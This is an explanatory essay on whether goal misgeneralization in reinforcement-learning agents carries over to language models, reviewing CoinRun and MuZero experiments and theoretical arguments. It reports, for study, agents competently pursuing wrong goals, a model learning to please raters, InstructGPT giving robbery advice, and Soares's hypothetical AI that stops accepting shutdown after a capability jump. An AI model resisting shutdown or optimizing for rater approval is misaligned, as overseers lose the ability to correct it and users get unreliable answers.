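# Whether the gap between learned dynamics and learned objectives in reinforcement learning carries over to language models

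## What the gap is and what it would mean for a language model to have it

Reinforcement learning trains software by reward. A program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts itself to score higher next time. Agents trained this way tend to do well in situations like those of their training. In unfamiliar ones, some still predict and navigate their environment competently but pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes a video-game agent that had always found its coin at the right-hand end of the level and kept running to the right even when the coin had been moved.

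The dynamics-objective gap is the finding that when an agent's situation changes, its knowledge of how its world works holds up better than its objective, meaning whatever its behavior aims at. Some writers on AI safety expect something similar of AI in general. Their slogan, which *You Are What You Eat* (2025) quotes from the researcher Nate Soares, is that capabilities generalize further than alignment.

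Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the obvious place to apply this idea, but it fits them awkwardly. An agent may have one part that predicts and another that scores, whereas a language model is a single network whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) hold both what it knows and how it behaves.

### The parts of an agent

A state is a description of how things stand at one moment, such as where a robot is and which doors are open. An action is something the agent can do next. The dynamics of the environment determine which state follows from a given state and action, and the reward is the number the agent receives for taking that action there. *Planning with Exploration* (2020) gives the standard statement of the agent's task: find the policy, the rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total of

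r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

Here s and a are the state and action at each step, r is the reward, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps from now counts as 7.29.

*Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (2023) defines the value of a state as the long-term total reward an agent can expect if it starts there and follows its policy. A value function gives this expected total, whereas reward scores a single step. For example, a delivery robot gets no reward for reaching the doormat of the right house, but that state has a high value because the reward is one move away.

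Model-free agents learn only a policy or a value function, by trial and error, and never explicitly predict the next state. A model-based agent also has a dynamics model, which predicts what happens next given a state and an action. The agent uses this model to plan by comparing courses of action before taking any. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats the dynamics model and the policy or value function as two separate places where learning can happen, which makes the gap easy to picture.

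Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe a model-based agent called PlaNet. PlaNet estimates the current state from its past observations and actions. It then generates many candidate sequences of actions, uses its dynamics model to predict where each would lead, and adds up the rewards that a third learned component, the reward model, predicts along the way. Ngo and colleagues point out that if the reward model is systematically wrong, a better dynamics model makes matters worse, because the agent plans more competently toward the wrong goal.

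Few agents separate dynamics from objective as clearly as PlaNet does. The agents in the coin experiment were model-free. They had a policy and a value function but no dynamics model that anyone could inspect, and the evidence that they understood their levels was that they kept getting past the obstacles. An objective may also sit in a reward predictor, in a value function, or only in the policy. A language model's lack of labelled parts therefore distinguishes it more from PlaNet than from the coin agents, which made the gap famous.

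### Goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit of the wrong goal in situations unlike those in training. Langosco and colleagues say it occurs when an agent earns low reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward from the one it was trained on. An agent that gets stuck in a corner also earns low reward, but that is a failure of capability.

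To make "appearing to optimize" precise, "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" compares two explanations of an agent's path: the agent is pursuing one of many possible rewards, or it is following an arbitrary rule that has no goal. Low reward counts as goal misgeneralization if the first explanation makes the path more probable than the second does. In a small grid, the method gave a probability above 0.999 that a path to the goal's former location was goal-directed, and about 0.07 for the path of an agent that had only memorized its moves. The method needs a prior over all the objectives an agent might have, and according to the paper the computation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, so it can't be used on a chatbot.

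*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) offers a looser definition that covers any learning system. Under this definition, a model is capable of a task if it can do the task well after a little tuning, either by prompting or by brief further training. Its behavior is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new situation, the model is capable of the task its designers intended, but its behavior is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally.

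This definition makes it possible to ask the question about language models, but it is harder to apply, because we have to know what the training rewarded before we can say that a model departed from it. Shah and colleagues propose as a possible case InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant that gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. Its training may have covered mostly innocent questions, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the training as well as "give an informative answer unless it does harm". But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first. If those raters preferred the robbery advice, the model learned what they rewarded, and its advice was not a case of misgeneralization.

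Good feedback does not remove the ambiguity, either. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, imagine an AI weather reporter whose developers can check its answers about temperature and rain but have no measurements of sunshine. In training, an honest reporter earns the same score as one that gives whatever answer humans would mark as true. They prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce the honest reporter, even if all the feedback is correct. The proof does not establish how often training goes wrong in practice.

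### How developers make a language model

Developers begin with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large amount of text. The resulting base model can continue a news article, a proof or a forum argument. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) note in *The Persona Selection Model* that doing this well requires factual knowledge, logical reasoning and some model of the people whose words it continues. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant through fine-tuning on example conversations and reinforcement learning on its own answers.

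Many developers now add a stage between the two, called midtraining, in which the model trains on selected documents. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and describes the stage as typically shorter and more specialized than pretraining, and longer than fine-tuning.

The training stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, 100 billion in midtraining, and another 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text it can handle. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's post-training at 45 billion tokens, under one percent of the pretraining figure. For SmolLM3, another open model, the same paper gives 8 trillion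 tokens for pretraining and 37.5 billion for post-training.

None of these stages adds a component that holds the model's objective. Ngo and colleagues say a single network could represent outcomes, predictions and plans implicitly in its weights, but they consider the extent to which existing networks do so an open question. Marks and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, compare the base model to an author who can write many characters, and they say post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure whether everything goal-directed about a chatbot belongs to that character. In one test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task the model favors (heads) and a harmful one (tails). The model continued the user's turn with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent, while its base model typically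 split about evenly across variants of the test. Post-training had therefore affected what the model wrote for the user as well as for the Assistant.

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) reports the closest thing to a value function that anyone has found in a language model. The researchers trained a small network to predict, from a language model's internal activity, whether its answer to a problem would be correct, and found that less than 1 percent of the neurons in a layer were enough. Silencing the top 1 percent in one layer cut accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 75.2 to 37.0 percent but barely affected recall of facts. This looks like a reward system separate from knowledge, although the neurons track the chance of success at a task the researchers chose, which is different from having success as an aim. Xu and colleagues also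 call the silencing experiments preliminary.

### The mapping and what a fair test of it needs

People who apply the gap to language models match the dynamics model with pretrained knowledge, and reward and value with post-trained dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way, such as refusing harmful requests, being honest or cheating on tests. The comparison has some basis. Langosco and colleagues write that in reinforcement learning, capabilities roughly correspond to understanding the dynamics, and goals to understanding the reward function. *You Are What You Eat* raises a corresponding concern that under a large change in the data, the structures behind a language model's alignment might prove more fragile than those behind its core capabilities.

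The pairing is still loose. A dynamics model predicts the consequences of the agent's own actions, whereas in pretraining a network learns to predict text that others wrote. Pretraining also shapes dispositions. Marks and colleagues cite work in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining text made the final assistant behave worse. Post-training, in turn, builds skills. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 improved at every post-training stage, although Ettinger and colleagues had already mixed instructions and worked reasoning into midtraining to prepare the model for post-training.

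A comparison between knowledge and dispositions can still be relevant to the gap if researchers can tell the two apart, test both under the same distribution shift (the same difference between training and test inputs), and score both relative to chance.

The hardest part is telling a failure of knowledge from a failure of disposition. If a chatbot misreads a dangerous request and therefore answers it, its knowledge has failed and its disposition may be intact. For reinforcement learning agents, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a reasonable procedure. It tests the agent on levels where the right and wrong goals coincide, then scores it on the wrong goal in levels where they differ. An agent that does well on both has kept its abilities. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026), fourteen language models performed a shopping task about equally well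 but differed almost threefold in how well they identified the task the user wanted done. On two harder benchmarks, 39 percent of the variation in this second skill was independent of capability, though the statistical support was borderline on one of them. Measuring the skill separately from capability is therefore feasible, but working out what somebody wants is arguably still a kind of knowledge, and very different from an objective.

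Comparing the robustness of a model's abilities and objectives requires testing both under the same shift, which is easy to neglect. If a model still recalls chemistry in Portuguese but stops being polite in very long conversations, those results don't show whether its knowledge or its politeness is more robust. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) test ability and refusal under the same change of input, but they do not treat the two scales as directly comparable.

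An agent can reach the right place by luck, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would have run into it anyway. Comparing a result with chance can also show that it is better than it looks. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) asked four models which values should guide a piece of advice, then scored how well the models' actual advice matched. When the models answered without first reasoning aloud, agreement was between 0.44 and 0.48 out of 1. Random labels would have scored about 0.30, so the models did follow their stated values, but poorly.

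### Two distinctions behind much of the dispute

Generalization is how well a trained property holds on new inputs while the weights stay fixed, and persistence is how well it holds when further training changes the weights. The coin-seeking agent failed to generalize, since nobody retrained it between its success and its failure. A chatbot can refuse consistently on new inputs and still stop refusing after a developer fine-tunes it on new data, which is a failure of persistence.

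Researchers often discuss the two together. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups agents that pursue the wrong objective in new environments with language models that become less safe after fine-tuning on harmless data, calling both unintended misgeneralization. *You Are What You Eat* also moves from one to the other within a few sentences, though it adds that little is known about how different structures compare in robustness. Fragility of one kind may predict fragility of the other, but that would need to be shown.

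A system can likewise have accurate information about what people value without acting on it. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learned, before the COVID-19 pandemic, to book Alice's meetings in restaurants. When the pandemic comes, the assistant has the information that Alice now prefers video calls, but it still books restaurants.

A long-running argument about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism about AI, concerns the same point. Critics said that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, had common sense about human wishes, and that MIRI had expected this to be hard. The reply, as the essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* paraphrases it, was that the hard part had always been getting an AI to care about human values, not getting it to understand them. The essay sides with the critics. It does not claim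 that GPT-4 cares about human values, but it argues that GPT-4 does more than understand them, because it will say which outcomes are good when asked, about as reliably as an ordinary person, and generally does what its user meant. According to the essay, MIRI had once counted building such a usable judge of outcomes among the hard problems too.

On the proposed mapping, an understanding of human values counts as knowledge, because what humans value is a fact about the world. A model that answers ethical questions well in an unfamiliar setting has shown that its knowledge generalizes. Much of the dispute over language models depends on these two distinctions. People who cite how little fine-tuning it takes to remove refusals are talking about persistence, while arguments based on a chatbot's sound moral judgment are often about knowledge.

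### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A delivery robot trains in buildings where the parcel always lies by a red door. It is then tested in buildings with five doors, one of them red, where the parcel lies by a random door. The robot's dynamics model predicts which of four positions a move will lead to, and it is right 98 percent of the time in training and 94 percent in testing, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The robot reaches the parcel on 97 of 100 training runs but only 20 of 100 test runs, the same rate as picking doors at random. It walks to the red door on 96 of the test runs, which rules out a general breakdown. The dynamics model has generalized to the test buildings, but the learned objective has not.

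Next, a chatbot post-trained only in English is tested in a second language. Its accuracy on four-option factual questions falls from 90 percent in English to 60 percent in the second language. It refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests in English and 65 of 100 in the second language. Both scores drop by 30 points, so there seems to be no gap.

Correcting for chance changes the comparison. Guessing yields 25 percent on the questions, so the chatbot's margin above chance has fallen from 65 points to 35, and it has kept 54 percent of its advantage. For refusals, a sensible baseline is how often it turns down harmless requests in similar wording. If that is 5 in 100 in both languages, its margin has fallen from 90 points to 60. It has kept 67 percent, so the refusals have held up better than the facts. But if the chatbot is confused in the second language and turns down 35 harmless requests in 100,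 the margin there is only 30 points. It has then kept 33 percent, so the refusals have held up worse than the facts, even though the raw count is still 65.

Neither calculation shows whether the chatbot understood the requests, so the testers ask it, in the second language, whether each one is harmful. It says yes to 92 of the 100. Since it complied with 35, at least 27 of those were requests it could recognize as harmful. Those 27 are the closest counterpart to the robot's walks to the red door. "Refuse harmful requests written in English" fitted the chatbot's training as well as "refuse harmful requests" did, just as "go to the red door" fitted the robot's. Training does not always produce the narrower rule. Ngo and colleagues report that InstructGPT, which learned from human feedback to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French.

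Finally, the developers fine-tune the chatbot on a few hundred recipes, and its refusals in English fall from 95 to 50. The requests are the same but the weights have changed, so this drop measures persistence and cannot be added to the evidence from the second language.

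## Experiments on game-playing and robot agents

The invented delivery robot had one score for its predictions and another for its deliveries. Real experiments seldom provide both. The most famous ones used agents that have no dynamics model, and most experiments on agents that do have one were designed to measure something other than the gap.

### Coins, cheese and keys

CoinRun, the game in which an agent kept running to the right after the coin had been moved, has randomly generated levels. The agent starts at the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching the coin and nothing for anything else. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested them on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place.

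An agent that runs to the right will still hit many coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that only pressed right, right-and-up or right-and-down got it in 55.50 percent, so the agent's success rate is little evidence that it was pursuing the coin. Armstrong and colleagues attributed the agent's small advantage to its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

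Since these agents are model-free, competent play is the only evidence that they learned the dynamics. It is fair evidence, but moving the coin left the jumps, pits and enemies unchanged. The shift only broke the link between the coin and the right-hand end of the level, so it could hardly have hurt anything except the objective. Changing gravity would be the opposite test. An agent that then fell into pits while still heading for the coin would show a gap in the other direction. CoinRun shows that an objective can fail while competence survives, but it doesn't show that objectives are more fragile than learned dynamics.

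The same paper has three more experiments. In one, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, then went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. It still relied on the corner when the training mazes spread the cheese over a small region around it, and stopped only once that region was quite large.

In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted it to reach yellow things or lines, and the training was consistent with both.

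The last game rewards the agent for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its own inventory, in the corner of the screen. Chasing the inventory keys looks more like a mistake about the world than a wrong goal, so even experiments meant to demonstrate goal misgeneralization probably included some failures of knowledge.

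### How much evidence the right goal needs

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents pursued it far more reliably, and more randomization helped further. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* shows that the percentage needed varies by game. It tested ordinary training on three games modelled on the earlier ones. In two, the agents kept learning the wrong goal until about 10 percent of the training levels distinguished the two goals. In the third, about 1 percent was enough.

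The paper also explains why a few informative levels may not help. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and a fraction α of the training levels distinguishes the intended goal from the wrong one. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 point on each of these levels and nothing on the others, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. Training never finds the exact best policy. If it stops anywhere within ε of the best score, and α is no larger than ε, it can stop at an agent with the wrong goal. For instance, if α is 0.01 and ε is 0.02, that agent's score is close enough to the best for training to stop. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Which policy training actually finds depends on what the network learns most easily.

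As a remedy, the paper proposes to keep choosing levels on which the agent has high regret, meaning that it scores far below the best possible score. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret on exactly the levels that expose that goal. The paper proves that if training brings the worst-case regret to within ε of its minimum, the agent will also score within ε of the best on any mixture of levels from the same game. In the experiments, the strongest version of the method, which could calculate the best possible score exactly, still performed well at every nonzero α tested. On keys and chests, a version that had to estimate that score did worse than ordinary training.

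Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom work at Aligned AI, tried a different remedy. Their proprietary method let an agent explore 50 levels with moved coins, without any reward, and compared what the agent saw with its training. The method produced two candidate goals, reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. After a person picked the second goal and the agent trained on it briefly, the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of test levels. The results of both remedies suggest that the coin agents learned a poor objective because their training levels fit both goals, rather than because objectives inherently generalize badly.

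Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked what agents do when training leaves the choice open. They trained 108 maze agents to seek objects with a particular color and shape, then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. To check for consistency they gave every object a score for each agent, so that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

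Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs. The agents had coherent preferences among objects they had never had to choose between. Shape usually mattered more than color, but the agent in the yellow-line maze had relied on color, so it is hard to predict which feature an agent will rely on.

Most of these agents went through two stages of training with a different target in each, and they still valued features of the first target after the second stage. Since the second stage changed the weights, this is evidence that learned objectives can persist through further training, and it counts against the view that objectives are the fragile part of an agent. The experiment used one kind of network and trained each agent only once, though the large number of agents partly makes up for that.

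### Two objectives in one agent

The CoinRun agent has an actor, which is its policy, and a critic, a value function that guides the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues examined the two separately. They ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

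They then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest value to the position just left of the wall, so an actor that shared its objective would have stopped there or come back. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and every time it went through and kept moving right. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, although the designers had rewarded neither.

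"The objective" of such an agent is therefore ambiguous. Anyone who inferred it from the value function would have mispredicted the agent's behavior every time. The mismatch is more striking because the actor and the critic share the network that processes the image and separate only after it.

### Old rewards in new levels, and new rewards

MuZero, a planning agent from DeepMind, comes closer to the textbook picture. It encodes its observations as an internal state, then predicts the next internal state and the reward for each action it considers. It also predicts the value of each state and which actions look promising, and uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions.

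*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) first tested MuZero on Procgen, the suite of 16 games that includes CoinRun. The agents trained on 500 levels of each game and were then scored on new levels, on a scale from 0 to 1. A comparable agent without a model, using the standard method of Q-learning, scored 0.36. An agent that learned a model but did not plan with it scored 0.45, and the full MuZero, which also planned with its model, scored 0.50.

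Self-supervision, or extra training to predict what the agent will observe or how its internal state will change, raised MuZero's score further. Reconstructing the image raised it to 0.57, and two methods that worked on the internal state raised it to 0.63 and 0.64. The benefit almost disappeared when the agent trained on only ten levels. Better knowledge of the game evidently helps an agent in new levels. But each result is one score for the whole agent, and unlike the test with the moved coin, the new levels did not distinguish an agent pursuing the right goal from one pursuing a wrong goal.

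In the second benchmark, Meta-World, a simulated robot arm performs tasks such as picking up or pushing an object. The agents trained on either 10 or 45 tasks and then attempted new ones, first without further training and then with some. The table gives their success rates.

| Training tasks | Agent | Training tasks | New tasks at once | New tasks after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Q-learning | 85.2% | 6.8% | 80.1% |
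| 10 | MuZero | 97.6% | 26.5% | 94.1% |
| 10 | MuZero with image reconstruction | 97.8% | 25.0% | 97.5% |
| 45 | Q-learning | 55.9% | 10.8% | 78.1% |
| 45 | MuZero | 77.2% | 17.7% | 76.7% |
| 45 | MuZero with image reconstruction | 74.9% | 18.5% | 81.7% |

MuZero's fall from 97.6 to 26.5 percent does not demonstrate the gap between learned dynamics and learned objectives, because each new task has a new reward function, whereas moving the coin leaves the reward function unchanged. The result is easy to misread because the arm obeys the same physics in the new tasks.

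In CoinRun the reward stays the same and the states change. An agent that had perfectly learned the intended objective would get the coin wherever it lay, so missing it is evidence that the agent learned the wrong objective. In Meta-World the designers replace the reward. An arm that had learned perfectly to open drawers might score nothing if it were now rewarded for pushing a block, because it had kept its old objective. A low score can mean that the old objective generalized well, or that the agent had no way to find out what the new one was.

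Anand and colleagues similarly point out that, during the further training, an agent that already knows the dynamics still has to discover what earns reward. They also suspect that MuZero's model is less general than it could be, because it learned from data about the training tasks and may over-represent what mattered in them. Agents with earlier training learned the new tasks faster than agents starting from scratch, but this was also true of the Q-learning agent, which has no dynamics model to carry over. Self-supervision, which was very useful in Procgen, did not consistently help on the new tasks.

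### Which part fails

Replacing one part of an agent with a perfect version can show whether that part is what fails in a new situation. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen et al., 2020) applied this test to MuZero's learned dynamics model. The study trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a small Pac-Man game and tested them on unfamiliar ones. Planning with the learned model helped very slightly at first, but hurt performance beyond 125 simulated moves per decision. Planning with the real game simulator worked better, but performance levelled off far below that of an agent trained on the new mazes.

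Since the simulator's dynamics are correct, Hamrick and colleagues attribute the remaining shortfall to the value function and the policy, which had not generalized. Of the results here, this comes closest to showing the gap in an agent with distinct parts. But the experimenters supplied the correct dynamics, and the improvement from swapping them in suggests that the agent's learned dynamics contributed to the original shortfall.

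A value function also reflects more than the agent's objective. It predicts total reward, which depends on both the objective and what the agent's actions will lead to. An agent with a clear objective can therefore still misjudge which action is better by mispredicting their results.

*The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) tested agents that had to reach the top left corner of a three-by-three grid, losing a point at every step. The data covered every move in layouts with one wall, but only a few moves in layouts with two. One agent learned values directly from the data, while another first learned a dynamics model and then learned values from moves simulated with that model.

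When the agents had data only along the path to the goal in the two-wall layouts, the agent without a model failed and the agent with one succeeded. In one cell, moving up had been better than moving right in every one-wall layout. Young and colleagues had predicted that the agent without a model would still prefer moving up in a layout where right was correct. The dynamics model predicted the agent's position almost perfectly throughout the new layouts. The learned dynamics therefore generalized better than the directly learned values, which is consistent with the gap, although the reward and the goal had never changed.

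The effect of a step depends only on where the agent is and whether a wall blocks the next cell, whereas the best route depends on the whole layout. Young and colleagues turn this intuition into a theorem. Suppose the reward is fixed and the learner knows what kinds of environment are possible. Call the observed moves D, and let

- H_B(D) be the value functions that fit D directly, in the sense that each state's value matches the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of where it leads
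- H_M(D) be the value functions that belong to some possible environment consistent with D.

Then H_M(D) is always contained in H_B(D), and is sometimes strictly smaller. Learning the dynamics first therefore rules out at least as many wrong values, and sometimes more. The advantage disappears if the environments share no structure, so that the learner can't infer anything about one state from what happens in another. In an open grid with no structure for the model to exploit, the agent with a learned model fell further behind as the grid grew.

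Dynamics models do not always generalize well, either. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested MuZero on two simple control games and the Atari game Breakout, comparing the rewards its model predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those actions earned. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the worse the prediction. Without the learned policy that normally guides the search, planning with the learned model failed completely in two of the games and did much worse than planning with the true dynamics in the third.

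MuZero plays well partly because its policy favors actions for which its model is accurate. This is strong evidence that an agent's world knowledge is not automatically broad. It doesn't establish that learned objectives generalize better than learned dynamics, because only the actions under consideration changed, not the games, and an error in predicted reward could come from predicting the wrong state or from assigning the wrong reward to the right state. Hamrick and colleagues found that the value function is also unreliable away from the agent's usual behavior. When they used the true simulator and a search that ignored the policy, the value function was the only learned part still in use, and performance collapsed.

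Other designs make it even harder to separate learned dynamics from learned objectives. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that set themselves intermediate targets and have an estimator that can reject bad ones. Judging whether a target is reachable depends on knowledge of what the agent can do, and rejecting unreachable targets changes what the agent aims at. According to the paper, improving the estimator reduces both capability failures and goal failures.

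### How separate the parts really are

Game-playing and robot agents differ a great deal in how separate their parts are, so the contrast between an agent with separate parts and a single network is only partly accurate. People who doubt that the gap carries over to language models often start from this contrast. The table lists the agents in order, from those with the most separate parts to those with the least.

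| Agent | What its dynamics part learns to predict | What the parts share |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled agent | Observations and actions, without any reward | An encoder, frozen before reward training |
| Grid agent with a learned model | Next observation, reward and end of game | One network for dynamics and reward, another for value |
| MuZero with self-supervision | Reward, value and policy, plus observations or internal states | The internal state |
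| MuZero | Reward, value and policy only | The internal state |
| CoinRun agent | It has no dynamics part | The network that processes the image |

*Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Satija and Pineau, 2018) describes the decoupled agent. Its dynamics module can learn from random movement, without a task. Training then freezes the encoder, which turns observations into an internal description, and a second module learns values and a policy from that description. If the reward changes, only the second module needs retraining. The objective still depends on the dynamics module's description of the world.

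In MuZero, a single function outputs both the next internal state and the reward, and all the parts train together, so the system is less modular than it looks in a diagram. The only training signal for its dynamics comes through reward, value and policy. Anand and colleagues reconstructed images from its internal state in one game. A few steps ahead, plain MuZero's state no longer contained the precise position of its own character, while the state of the version trained to reconstruct images still did. Plain MuZero mostly learns the things about the world that matter for its rewards. A language model's pretraining involves no reward, so in this respect it is closer to the decoupled agent than to MuZero.

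The CoinRun agent, at the bottom of the table, is a single network, and it gave the clearest demonstration of an agent that remained competent while pursuing the wrong objective. The fact that a language model is a single network therefore doesn't by itself rule out the gap.

A fair comparison would test an agent like the decoupled one in a situation that strains both its dynamics and its objective, and score its predicted next states and predicted rewards separately. None of the experiments above does this. The maze studies of 2025 and 2026, like the earlier CoinRun work, used model-free agents. The comparison would also have to account for how often feedback arrives, since a dynamics model gets it at every step, while a game like CoinRun gives a reward at most once a level.

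## Theoretical arguments for and against the carry-over

The best-known theoretical argument for a gap in AI generally also concerns feedback, but its source rather than its frequency. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), a co-founder of MIRI, argues that the world corrects false beliefs, while nothing comparable corrects wrong goals. He concludes that once an AI's capabilities start to generalize far, they will generalize further than its alignment. Capabilities here are knowledge and skills that could serve almost any aim, and alignment is the match between what an AI aims at and what people want from it. Other writers have argued the opposite, that alignment generalizes further.

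Both sides wrote mostly about AI in general. Their arguments apply to language models only if they hold for a single network that contains both knowledge and objective, not just for an agent like PlaNet that keeps the two in separate parts.

### Feedback from the world

Yudkowsky argues that training corrects a model's beliefs more reliably than its goals. If a model predicts that a dropped glass will float, the prediction fails and training adjusts the weights. Other false beliefs about gravity also lead to failed predictions, so training pushes toward a single answer. He applies the same argument to the methods a model uses to form beliefs, since bad methods produce bad predictions. But training doesn't correct a wrong goal that leads to the same behavior as the right goal throughout training. Many wrong goals would, and Yudkowsky thinks a system could reflect on any of several of them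 without finding a reason to drop it. He also believes that effective thinking has a fairly simple core, which is why people could reach the Moon with brains that evolved for other purposes, and that alignment has no such core.

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, compares capabilities to a well that many kinds of training slide into, because they all teach the same lessons about accurate thinking. The well has a free parameter, which is what the system aims at. A formula for an ideal planner makes this more exact. The planner chooses the action a with the highest value of

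Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes o. P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome if the planner takes action a, and U(o) is how much the planner favors that outcome. Almost anything the planner observes is evidence about P. An observation tells it that U is wrong only if it already has some reason to care what its designers intended.

The argument depends only on a training process that determines some of a system's properties and leaves others open, as the coin agents' training did, although in this form it seems to require separate parts.

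Soares illustrates the danger with an imaginary company whose AI learns to pursue goals stated in English, to let its operators remove it from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. Its capabilities then improve suddenly, which Soares calls a sharp left turn. The AI still avoids persuading itself that bad situations are unlikely, as it was trained to, because accurate beliefs help with any aim. But it is no longer willing to be shut down, because it could achieve very little afterward. Yudkowsky compares training an AI to accept shutdown to teaching a system that has mastered arithmetic a special exception, that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception may hold on the training problems but will probably fail on new ones.

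That part of the argument applies to fewer dispositions than the slogan suggests. Accepting shutdown interferes with nearly every long-term plan, but being polite or declining to explain how to make a poison interferes with few. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about shutdown, a language model's other dispositions might generalize well.

Pretraining text reflects what people value as much as it reflects chemistry, and a network that gets those values wrong will make worse predictions. Yudkowsky's own argument therefore implies that a language model will learn a good deal about human values. Soares wrote in 2022 that he wouldn't be reassured by models that answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions. Chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but in his view that doesn't make a more intelligent chimpanzee more likely to give up its hunger and eat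 only to spread its genes. He admits it is inconvenient that skeptics may find no evidence to change their minds until it is too late.

A shared network makes one important difference, because a language model begins post-training with concepts such as harm and honesty already in place, while the coin agents had to build an objective out of what they saw on the screen. Post-training may only have to attach behavior to one of these concepts, and the behavior could then generalize as broadly as the concept does. A commenter on Byrnes's *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), a long review of this debate, similarly argues that goals based on concepts generalize further than goals based on sensations. InstructGPT's ability to follow instructions in French fits this idea.

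But a language model also has concepts that would make bad goals, such as what a rater would approve of. Yudkowsky points out that raters make predictable mistakes, so the goal of pleasing them may explain their ratings better than the goal of being right.

### Broad skills and self-repair

Lucius Bushnaq, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, argues in the post *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (August 19, 2026) that AIs' confusion about what their supervisors want is not the main problem. He emphasizes two other mechanisms.

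One argument for the carry-over is that general capabilities reduce almost any loss, the number that training is meant to lower. Real training environments are full of mislabelled data, bugs and loopholes, so they never reward exactly what their designers intended. This does limited damage to capabilities. If developers want a model to memorize weather records but train it on the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, it will be bad at weather but will still have learned a lot. Errors in training do more damage to values, because far fewer reward signals produce the intended ones. If raters reward agreeableness more than sincerity, the model learns to be agreeable.

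Bushnaq even expects training to select against good values, because an AI with humanlike empathy might spend some of its effort wondering whether solving millions of calculus problems was the best use of its time, and would lose out to one that only solved the problems. This is speculative, since nobody knows whether the distraction would reduce performance enough to matter.

The mechanism works as well in one network as in several, but it doesn't produce the gap between learned dynamics and learned objectives, because a model that becomes agreeable when raters reward agreeableness has learned what it was trained to learn. Bushnaq acknowledges that the problem goes beyond generalization, since trainers may be selecting for the wrong thing from the start. If so, a language model could have good knowledge and bad dispositions even in familiar situations.

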